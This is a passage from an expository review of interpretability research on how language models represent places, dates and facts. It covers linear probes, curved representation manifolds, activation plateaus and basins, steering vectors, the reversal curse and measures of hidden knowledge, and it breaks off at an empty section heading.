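In the best-known search for such a surface, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the state at the last token of its name. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe predicts. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² was 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

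Such a probe might draw the map itself. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the model to have a separate marker for each country, in nearly perpendicular directions. A probe could then predict latitude by multiplying each marker by the latitude of its country:

predicted latitude = 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) + …

The latitudes here are approximate. This formula puts every French town in the middle of France and still gets a high R², although the model has only unconnected clusters.

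To test this, they withheld a whole country from the probe's training. If the markers were unconnected, the probe would have learned no location for the missing country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would score 0.5. In the largest model, the error was 0.07 when the country was included and 0.16 when it was left out. The probes generally got the direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

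Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, because markers for larger areas, such as continents, could also help place a missing country. They conjectured that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones.

Names also give away locations through their spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's R² with a floor, which simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows:

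share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, for example, an R² of 0.8 means the probe has recovered 60% of what the simple features left unexplained. Garg applied a floor computed from the input text alone to four well-known probing studies, one of them on geography. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A high R² for latitude therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model has learned where places are.

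### A curved surface can contain islands

Newer work makes the choice between markers and a map less stark. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used the same data but searched for any smooth function of a date or location that a linear probe can read from the internal states of Llama-2-7B, instead of fixing in advance what the probe should predict. Some of these functions were high in one decade or one American state and low elsewhere. The representations of dates lay along a curve, and those of places lay on a curved sheet.

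The curvature explains how both can be true. If the years from 1950 to 2020 lay on a straight line, any linear score would rise or fall steadily along it, or stay constant, so no score could be high for the 1980s alone. On an arc, a score measured along the direction from the arc's centre to the 1980s is highest at the 1980s and lower at both ends. A model with one continuous timeline can therefore have a marker for the 1980s, and a curved map can have one for each country, so finding such markers is not evidence of islands. But the method only fits smooth functions, so it would also fit a smooth surface through tightly packed islands.

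Modell also tested whether Llama uses the curve. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added the curve's vector for a chosen year to the state at the end of the title and measured how often the model's answer for the release year was within two years of the chosen year. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20.

This is nearly the opposite of Rana's result, in which moves worked only after the onset. Modell changed the state at the subject, while Rana changed it at the last position. We would expect both results if attention extracts the answer from the subject in the middle of the network, because the subject's state would matter only before the extraction and the last position's state only after it. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the agreement is only approximate.

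The shapes seem to come from the models' training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives them mathematically for simple word vectors. Months and other recurring times form circles, historical dates form curved lines, and places form curved sheets. The same shapes appear in large language models. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models tuned to locate places from descriptions represent positions more precisely in later layers. That study used a nonlinear probe, which can recover a location whether the representations form separate clusters or a continuous surface.

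### Why a straight move can leave the surface

If answers lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them passes through places where the model's states don't normally occur. If the seven days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, for example, Tuesday and Friday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them would be only cos 77° ≈ 0.22 from the centre. That point is between 0.8 and 1.2 from all seven days, so it doesn't clearly belong to any of them. The midpoint of the shorter arc is 0.45 from both Wednesday and Thursday, and 2 from Sunday.

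Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama-3.1-8B. Their questions were small sums about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 states of questions with the same answer, much as Rana did, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a loop for weekdays and months, but open for letters and ages.

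Then they replaced the model's state with 50 successive points along each route. On the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the most probable answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. In some cases, unrelated words became more probable near the middle than any of the expected answers. Across the four tasks, outputs along the straight lines were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those along the curves.

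Distances along the curve also matched the differences between the model's normal output probabilities. For ages, the correlation was above 0.99, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. The researchers then searched for states that would make the output change smoothly from one answer to the next. The paths they found bent towards the curve, although the search did not require this. For weekdays, the paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

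This is the best current evidence that a model's answers depend on a curved arrangement of its states, but it has limits as evidence about facts. The tasks require arithmetic, and their answers have a natural order that the researchers used to draw the curve. Layer 28 of 32 is also late enough that the objection to Rana's late moves applies here. No weekday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the stretch of curve between them is an interpolation.

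Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect for a quantity that really is continuous. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers, and the model inferred each list's average and spread. States for different averages formed a curve. When the researchers moved a state in a straight line from an average of 300 towards one of 700, the outputs around 500 were much more spread out than they should have been. Following the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

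Rana's moves jump the full distance between two centroids, so they avoid the middle of the line. But they can still miss the surface because they keep the state's offset from the old centroid. If the surface slopes differently around Argentina than around Chile, an offset that lies along the surface near Chile may point away from it near Argentina.

It is an open question whether Rana's answers form a surface. Readability depends only on which centroid is nearest, so it would be just as high if the answers formed separate islands. Sarfati and colleagues point out that categories such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons have no natural continuity, and the same could be said of sports. Countries have neighbours on a map, but no answer lies halfway between "Argentina" and "Chile".

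### Regions that depend on context

A surface could also consist of many small regions, each with its own shape. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe the states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in this way. They fitted up to 32,000 overlapping clouds to 100 million states and gave each cloud ten directions of its own:

state ≈ centre of the region + variation within the region

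Some regions corresponded to a single word across contexts, others to a broad theme such as films. Neighbouring regions often had related meanings, and several together covered a larger concept, such as emotions. In most tests, moving a state towards a region's centre steered the model's text better than the features researchers usually use. On this view, a fact could have its own region and still belong to a larger group of regions. But the method divides any set of states into regions, so its borders may not match divisions that exist in the model.

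The regions also shift with the surrounding text. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the feelings a word evokes or how it looks and sounds. For each word, they calculated

displacement = state in the new sentence − state in the neutral sentence

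In 23 models with up to 32 billion weights, context moved different words in different directions. The leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in these displacements, whereas it would explain most of it if all words moved alike. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less than others, and concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones.

Despite this, the pattern was similar across models. Hu and colleagues could predict how a word would move in one model from the words that moved similarly in another, with accuracy well above chance. They conclude that a concept's relation to other concepts stays stable while its position changes with context.

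This is compatible with Rana's centroids, which hardly depended on the wording, because Hu and colleagues measured the state at the word itself, while Rana measured the state from which the model produces its answer. The state at "France" may well differ between a question about its capital and one about its food, while every question answered with "Paris" still ends up near the same centroid.

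## Do the regions pull disturbed states back?

Rana's experiments show where the states of different questions end up, but not what happens to a state after it is disturbed. An experimenter can test this by shifting a state in an early layer, running the remaining layers, and measuring how far a later state or the output is from where it would have been without the shift.

The difference can be small even if the layers did not pull the state back. Suppose an experimenter adds a push of length 10 after layer 2, and every later layer adds the same vector it would have added without the push. The final state is then off by 10, which hardly shows on a graph if the final states of two unrelated prompts lie 1,000 apart. States also grow longer from layer to layer, so a push that is large relative to an early state can be small relative to a late one.

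The length of the original push is therefore a useful baseline for the final gap. A gap of more than 10 would mean that the layers amplified the push, and a smaller gap would mean that they removed part of it, as happened in the experiments in *Detecting the Disturbance*. Most other studies measure only how far a state can move before the output changes a lot, which is a test of flatness.

### Plateaus around a model's own states

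In an *Interim research report* on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) shifted an early state. Small shifts hardly changed the late layers, and a shift towards another real state had more effect than one in a random direction. Both results could be signs of error correction. In a note added later, they were less confident in the second result, because Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, had found that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference.

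The first effect, the plateau, has held up better. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) suggest where in the network it arises.

One of the paths on which Janiak and colleagues found plateaus led from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "in". They plotted

share of the change = d(α) / d(1)

where d(α) is the distance between the final state of the first prompt and the final state after moving a fraction α of the way to the second. For this pair the share stayed low, jumped, and then levelled off. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" it rose almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues conclude that mist and dust probably lie in one region, with no border to cross. Because they divide each curve by its own total, though, a steady rise doesn't show how much the output changed overall.

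They then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were steeper in larger models, in both model families tested. The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and became steeper with training, so the regions are learned rather than a side effect of the architecture. The steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

The researchers visualised the regions by taking a flat slice of the state space through three real states and colouring each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of those three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed, they formed solid patches with increasingly sharp borders, and in some slices a patch seemed to split in two. Training may sharpen existing borders, add new ones, or both.

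The regions also appear to be far larger than polytopes, the small cells into which the gates in a feed-forward layer divide the state space. Within a polytope, the layer behaves almost like a single linear formula. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the start and the end of a path. Typically hundreds or thousands had flipped, while the output suggested that the path crossed only one region border. The count leaves out gates that flipped and flipped back, as well as all the gates in earlier layers, so the path must cross even more polytopes. This evidence is indirect, since nobody measured the size of the regions themselves.

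It is less clear that any of these regions corresponds to a fact. Janiak and colleagues replaced the state only at the last position, after the first layer, and left the rest of the first prompt in place. At that depth, the state probably reflects little beyond the last word, and in their example pairs only the last word differed. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" both end in "is". If an experimenter swapped their early states at that position, later attention heads could still draw on "France" in the prompt, and the model would probably still answer "Paris". To find the border between "Paris" and "Tokyo", the experimenter would have to change the state at the word "France", or at the last position in a much later layer. When Janiak and colleagues repeated their experiment after layer 7 in Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother, but the jump remained.

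Plateaus vary in width. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) pushed four kinds of early states in random directions and measured how far each could be pushed before the final state moved by more than a fixed distance. States that GPT-2 had produced itself could be pushed furthest. Random points with the same mean and pattern of variation as these states could not be pushed as far, and neither could artificial states built from *latents*, the features that a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network) finds in a model's states.

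A special mechanism for correcting errors could explain this, but so could ordinary good performance. A model meets many inputs that differ slightly and call for the same continuation. If its output changed abruptly around the states these inputs produce, it would often be wrong, so training should make the output change little there, with or without a special mechanism.

### Does the correction spare some directions?

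The theory that networks clean up interference between their features predicts, more specifically, that a model should react more strongly to a shift along a single feature than to an equally large shift spread over several. This is because a useful correction would suppress the faint false readings that active features cause in others, but let a real feature through.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in June 2026. Adding a vector to a state usually changes its length as well as its direction, and the length alone could affect the result. They avoided this by rotating the state a towards a direction d:

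a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, and d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. For example, rotating a state of length 10 by 30° leaves about 8.7 along its original direction and adds 5 along d⊥, keeping its length at 10.

Their candidate features came from matched prompts. The difference between the average states for prompts like "She ran home" and "He ran home" gave a direction for gender, and similar sets gave directions for wealth, sentiment, verb tense, and various human and programming languages. They rotated states at layer 2 by larger and larger angles and noted the angle at which the state near the end of the model had moved beyond a threshold. Then they did the same with mixtures of two directions and fitted the exponent p in

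(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

In this formula, α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which each direction alone breaks the plateau, φ sets the proportions of the mixture, and α is the angle at which the mixture breaks it.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the shift matters, once the two directions are measured on the same scale. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives

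sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is 1 for p = 2 and rises to 1.41 as p grows without limit.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts and between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control directions. One kind consisted of differences between randomly paired prompts, so these directions varied in the same way as real states and lacked only a shared concept. The choice of baseline, which had weakened the earlier results on GPT-2, is therefore less likely to explain the difference. Gradually turning the feature directions into random ones lowered p steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The median was also above 2 in five other models.

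The effect is consistent but small. A p of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be only about 5% stronger than a single direction (measured by the sine of the angle). The true p may be higher, since directions from matched prompts are unlikely to coincide exactly with the model's features. In a small artificial network whose features the researchers knew, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions that were moderately off.

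The experiment shows that early shifts along certain directions have a larger effect, but it doesn't show that the model undoes shifts along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that plateaus might reflect a learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or a mechanism that moves stray states back onto the surface where the model's states normally lie. Such a mechanism would not necessarily return a state to the place it came from. A high p is also not enough to identify a feature. When they searched for directions with the highest p, they found in preliminary results that some did not otherwise behave like features.

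### Circles through the state space

The most detailed study of the space between states is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire and several universities. Instead of rotating a state by a few angles, they draw a full circle through it:

γ(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

where x is the state and u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. At 0° the circle passes through the state and at 180° through its opposite, and every point on it has the same length. The researchers send the whole circle through one or more layers, which turns it into a distorted loop, and measure the loop's *speed*, the distance the output travels for each small step in θ. Where the speed is low, the layers pack neighbouring states together more tightly than elsewhere on the circle. Where it is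 high, they spread them apart.

Finlayson and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, using states from randomly chosen tokens in ordinary documents. The speed was low around each state and peaked at about 90° on either side. Synthetic states were also in slow stretches, so a slow stretch alone does not distinguish real states from synthetic ones.

Natural and synthetic states behaved differently when the circle passed through two states and its points were then run through several layers. Between two natural states, the output moved slowly near each one and fast in between, in a stretch the researchers call a barrier. Two synthetic states usually shared one slow stretch with no barrier. The height of the barrier separated natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the method for making synthetic states. The synthetic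 states that were harder to tell from real ones had the same average and pattern of variation as real states, so the barriers don't come from those statistics.

The barriers are good evidence that layers drive different natural states apart, but weaker evidence that layers pull disturbed states back, because the study compares the output's speeds along the circle with one another rather than with the input's speed. On a circle of radius 10, the input moves at a speed of 10 per radian. If the output moved at 12 near the natural states and at 40 between them, a graph would show two clear basins, but neighbouring states within a basin would still be moving apart. The layers bring states closer together along the circle only if the output's speed falls below 10. In this study, "attracting basin" therefore means a place that expands less than its surroundings, which is a looser sense of attraction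 than Khona and Fiete's.

Changes in the states' length come closer to showing a correction. Natural states generally grow longer from layer to layer, while many synthetic ones shrink. Shrinking is unlikely to happen by chance, because a random addition in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to the state and so tends to lengthen it slightly. For example, a state of length 10 that receives an addition of length 2 ends up with a length of about 10.2. To shorten the state, a layer has to add something that points partly against it, which removes part of what was there.

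After more layers, the synthetic states began to grow at nearly the normal rate, and Finlayson and colleagues infer that the model had moved them into more natural parts of the space. This is plausible, but very different states can have the same growth rate. A synthetic state also has no original position to return to. The result suggests that the layers make strange states more ordinary, but it doesn't show that they would restore the state for France after a push towards the state for Japan.

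In some tests, the researchers removed the context and left only the studied token and a beginning-of-text marker. They did this because their own observations and those of Shinkle and Heimersheim suggested that feed-forward layers do most of the correcting, and attention has almost nothing to add without context. The growth patterns looked similar when they kept the context. But factual recall needs the context, because the last position receives both the subject and the relation through attention. A disturbed state at "is" could recover because attention heads deliver "Paris" again from the intact state at "France", and a test without context can't detect this recovery.

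### Steering as a move across a border

Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its states. If the states lie in separate basins, steering should work when the vector moves a state across a border and fail when it moves the state too little or too far.

Finlayson and colleagues examined this for refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests, and mapped the space along that direction at every token of the model's replies. Many of the maps showed two basins, one containing states from helpful replies and the other containing states from refusals. They then gave the model the harmless question "Why is the sky blue?" and moved the state into the refusal basin at only the first token of the reply. The model refused to answer, and the states at the following tokens also fell into the refusal basin.

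The reply's opening words could also explain this, even if the basin did not hold the later states in place. The model takes its own earlier text as input, so once a reply has begun as a refusal, those words make further refusal more likely.

Language gave a clearer test because the script of a single token usually identifies the language. The researchers used the difference between the average states of English and Chinese texts at layer 16 as the steering vector. Along this direction they again found two basins, one where the model produced English and one where it produced Chinese. They then compared two ways to choose the strength of the push. The first used the same strength for all states, tuned on 1,000 examples. The second chose a strength for each state that would move it to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin.

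On 10,000 tokens from general web text, the model's most probable token was clearly not Chinese in 8.2% of cases with the fixed strength and in 6.6% with the individual one. The share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. The best strength for each token, found by trial, would have given 3.9% clearly non-Chinese tokens and 82.4% Chinese ones. The gain over the tuned fixed strength is modest, but the method located its target from the geometry alone, without checking which language came out. The slow points therefore carry information about the model's behaviour. A point in a slow region is also a safe target even if nothing pulls states towards it, because small errors in aim have little effect there.

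### One contractive map for each concept

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs*, Chytas and Singh make the bolder proposal that a model's layers act like a mathematical system that repeatedly applies contractive maps, which bring any two points closer together. Repeating one such map leads every starting point toward the same final point, which would be a true attractor.

The proposal is based on prompts clustering by topic. In one example, 28 prompts, seven each about the worlds of The Lord of the Rings, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter, formed four clusters at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. Programming languages separated best at layer 19, literary works at layer 18 and natural languages at layer 27. In each case, "attractor" means the average state of the prompts about one concept, at a layer the researchers chose for separating the concepts well.

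These averages capture the subject. When Chytas and Singh scored the vocabulary against the average for The Lord of the Rings, the top tokens included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", although the prompts didn't contain these words. Subtracting the average layer 16 state of toxic texts also made a model's rewrites of such texts much less toxic. A cluster and a useful direction would be enough to explain both results, even if nothing pulled disturbed states back.

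To support the dynamical claim, they fitted a map of the form

φ(v) = Mv + t

where M is a matrix that shrinks distances and t is a fixed vector. They looked for the M, the t and the number of repetitions that would carry the prompts' states at layer 0 as close as possible to their states at the layer where the cluster forms. Each concept got its own M and t. In their plots, the transformed points land near the real ones.

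A good fit of this kind does not show that the layers repeat the map, because the fit uses only the two ends of the path. For example, if states were single numbers and two prompts started at 8 and 16 and ended at 1 and 2, halving three times would fit perfectly. But the first state could have gone from 8 to 50, then to −3 and finally to 1. Testing the claim would require comparing the repeated map with the states at the layers in between.

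A tight cluster also guarantees a reasonable fit. If M is zero and t is the average of the cluster, φ sends every starting point to t, and its error for each final state is that state's distance from t. This map is as contractive as a map can be, and it would fit any group of states that lie close together, however they got there. A better fit would have to predict the differences between states within a cluster, ideally for prompts not used in the fitting.

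Fitting a separate map for each concept also raises a difficulty, because a model has only one set of layers. A single contractive map would bring Gandalf and Luke Skywalker to the same point. The model would need to apply one map to Tolkien prompts and another to Star Wars prompts, and whatever chooses between them would already have recognised the subject. Chytas and Singh allow for systems of several maps, but leave open how a model would choose between them. They also didn't disturb any states to test whether those states return to a concept's average.

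### Can different prompts reach the same state?

In a Hopfield network, a damaged pattern and the original can end in exactly the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that in transformers, by contrast, different prompts almost surely lead to different states. "The capital of France is" and "Which city is France's capital?" would therefore produce different states even if the model answered "Paris" to both, and each state would in principle still contain the wording of its prompt.

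The proof rules out states merging exactly, but it doesn't rule out a pull. If every layer halved the distance between two states, after 30 layers they would be about a billion times closer together but still not identical. More importantly, any difference that survives, however small, can grow again if a later layer amplifies it. States that gather in the middle of a network can therefore separate before the end, whereas nearby states in a true attractor would stay together.

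### From tokens and topics to single facts

The basins in these experiments correspond to things other than individual facts. Janiak and colleagues mostly found borders between prompts with different last words, while Finlayson and colleagues found them between randomly chosen tokens, between languages, and between refusing and complying. The directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested represent general properties such as gender. Chytas and Singh came closest to facts, using 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, on topics such as birthplace, genre and awards. At layer 24, states for questions about the same author were more similar than states for questions about different authors. But questions about the same author have different answers, so each cluster corresponds to an author rather than a single fact. Rana's centroids instead group questions by their answer.

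The difference matters because a pull towards the centre of a large region could damage a fact. If the layers drew every state about France towards the average state about France, they would erase what distinguishes a question about its capital from one about its language. The layers can correct errors in such a region only if they remove some differences and preserve others. They may well preserve a shift from "Paris" towards "Lyon", since a real change of answer would look the same.

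We also cannot assume that small regions behave like large ones. Finlayson and colleagues expect the geometry to be more complicated for very similar states, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts. The two prompts about France and Japan are an example, since both end in "is".

Rana's material would allow a direct test. The states of questions answered with "Argentina" gather around their centroid for about ten layers after the onset. An experimenter could push one of these states in a random direction just after the onset layer and compare its path through those ten layers with that of the undisturbed state. "Argentina" would have a basin in anything like the strict sense only if the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed states shrank and the paths of different questions also converged.

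## Why does a model reach some facts it holds and miss others?

If a model answers a question by moving its state to a region, facts that came up often in training should be easier to reach than rare ones. The lookup account predicts the same. In an associative memory, each repetition of "The capital of France is Paris" can add another copy of the product of content and cue to the weights, which raises the score of "Paris" without changing the cross-talk from other facts. We therefore can't use better recall of frequent facts to decide between navigation and lookup. Facts that a model produces in one setting but not in another are more informative.

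### Popular and rare facts

Two 2023 studies, by Mallen and colleagues and by Kandpal and colleagues, linked language models' accuracy to the popularity of the subject and the amount of evidence about it in the training text. Researchers usually took this to mean that models lack the capacity to store rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues argue that the strongest models now store most rare facts but fail to recall them.

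One study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model *encodes* this fact if it can either complete the original passage, cut off just before the answer, or answer a question placed at the end of that passage. A model *knows* the fact if it can answer all four questions asked without the passage, two about the club and two about the band. To pass the completion test or any of the questions, the model must give more right than wrong answers in eight tries.

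GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without *thinking*, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, such models failed to recall 26% to 34%. Popularity affected recall much more than it affected encoding, for example in Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Least viewed fifth of pages | Most viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Known without thinking, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
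| Known with thinking, if encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Smaller models still fail to store many facts. The version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23%.

The contrast between storage and recall comes partly from how they are defined, though. Suppose a model passes any single test with probability 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, and that the tests are independent. It would pass at least one of two tests for 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, but all four for only 81% and 52%. Rare facts would look almost fully stored but badly recalled even if the Wikipedia passage gave no help. Tests of the same fact are not independent, which makes the effect smaller, but the definitions must still account for some of the gap.

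The effect of thinking is harder to explain this way. In the models built for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but didn't know, and at most 20% of those it didn't encode. Each question needs only one fact, so Calderon and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have worked out the answers from other facts. More probably, the intermediate text supplies words that act as better cues or lead to a state from which the model can reach the answer.

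Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page views because they had no access to the training data. Page views don't measure how often a fact appeared in that data, or in how many different sentences.

### Repetition and variety

Experiments with invented facts can separate holding a fact from being able to reach it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies. A model's ability to answer questions about a biography it had memorised depended on whether training had presented the information in varied wordings.

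A plausible reason is that a model trained on only one wording of a fact can learn to rely on any of the words that come before it. Suppose the only sentence about an invented person is "Lena Hoff was born in Oslo and studied chemistry", and training repeats it a thousand times. The model can predict "chemistry" from all the preceding text, including "Oslo", so it may never link "chemistry" to the name alone. The question "What did Lena Hoff study?" contains only part of that text, and the model may miss the answer. If other sentences mention chemistry before Oslo, or leave Oslo out, the name is the only reliable cue, so training has to link it to "chemistry".

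On the region view, a thousand identical sentences teach the model one path to "chemistry", while varied sentences teach it to get there from many starting points. That would also fit Liang and colleagues' finding that recall fell to almost nothing outside the single template used in training.

Varied wording may also explain why Calderon and colleagues found that models complete rare facts in the original passage more easily than they recall them from a question. A fact that appears only on one obscure page and a few copies of it has probably been worded only one way. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models in their study. A test would require counting both the mentions of each fact and its distinct wordings in the training text.

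### From "A is B" to "B is A"

A model can also sometimes recall a fact in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, report that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team paired invented names with invented descriptions and trained existing models further on sentences that gave each fact in one order only, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than random words.

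An associative memory should behave exactly like this. If k is the vector for the name, v is the vector for the description, and both have length 1, the memory stores the fact as

W = vkᵀ

Multiplying W by k, the name, gives v, the description. Multiplying W by v gives v(k · v), which is close to zero if the two vectors are unrelated. The weights contain the name, because Wᵀv = k, but a forward pass multiplies by W and never by its transpose.

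The geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe should not have this problem. It scores a link by the dot product of two vectors, which doesn't depend on their order, so a director and her film get the same score whichever comes first. A Hopfield network is also symmetric. In the four-unit network that stored France and Paris, holding the "Paris" units fixed makes the others settle on "France".

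The reversal curse is therefore evidence that neither of these memories fully accounts for facts that a model learns from a few sentences, but some geometric accounts are consistent with it. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, the vector for France contains a code for Paris, but nothing puts a code for France into the vector for Paris. Rana's regions also don't predict that a model can reverse a fact, because they describe where questions with the same answer end up, and the forward and reversed questions have different answers.

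The models also learned the new facts after their general training, which is unusual. In an experiment by Noroozizadeh and colleagues, a lookup table formed much sooner than the geometry, so brief additional training might produce only one-way memory, even if longer training would add symmetric memory.

Later work showed that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Additional training with a modified method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

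In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the training text instead. They trained models on every passage twice, once normally and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They think the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because the frequency of facts falls steeply from the most common to the rarest. Texts probably mention the capital of France many times in both orders, but mention many rare facts in only one.

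The difference has become much smaller in the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues call a question direct if it asks for the item that comes second in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse if it asks for the first. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them.

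Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, but the multiple-choice result does not establish this. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the options include "Oasis". A model could start from each option and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which would require only the association in the order the model learned it, from Oasis to the Boardwalk.

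### Right answers that a model never gives

Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it when the order doesn't change. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this difference with a score K. For one question, they collect right and wrong candidate answers, give each a score, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

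K depends on how the candidates are scored. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the candidate, or of answering "True" when asked whether the candidate is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe applied to the model's state after it has processed the question and the candidate. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference *hidden knowledge*.

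They illustrate this by asking Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, which makes "BMW" a plausible wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
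| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The main experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The difference ranged from 57% in Gemma to 14% in Llama, where the model's own "True" judgments did almost as well as the probe. Much of what Llama fails to generate in response to an open question can therefore be found by asking it whether a proposed answer is true.

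In the most extreme cases, the model practically never generates the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the missing correct answers added, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

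A thousand sampled answers to the same question are less varied attempts at recall than they seem, because the model starts each one from the same state at the end of the prompt, with the same probabilities for the first token. Sampling makes different draws from these probabilities, but it doesn't give the model a new cue for the fact or start it from a different state. Thinking changes the text before the answer and the states that follow, which may be why it recovers facts that repeated sampling misses.

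The probe also has an easier task than the model because it reads a state that already contains the candidate answer, as a multiple-choice question does. Its success shows that the model can recognise whether "Volvo Buses" fits the question, but not that the state before the answer pointed to "Volvo Buses". Both accounts allow for this difference, because the candidate can act as an extra cue or start the state in a more favourable place.

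### Where the gap disappears

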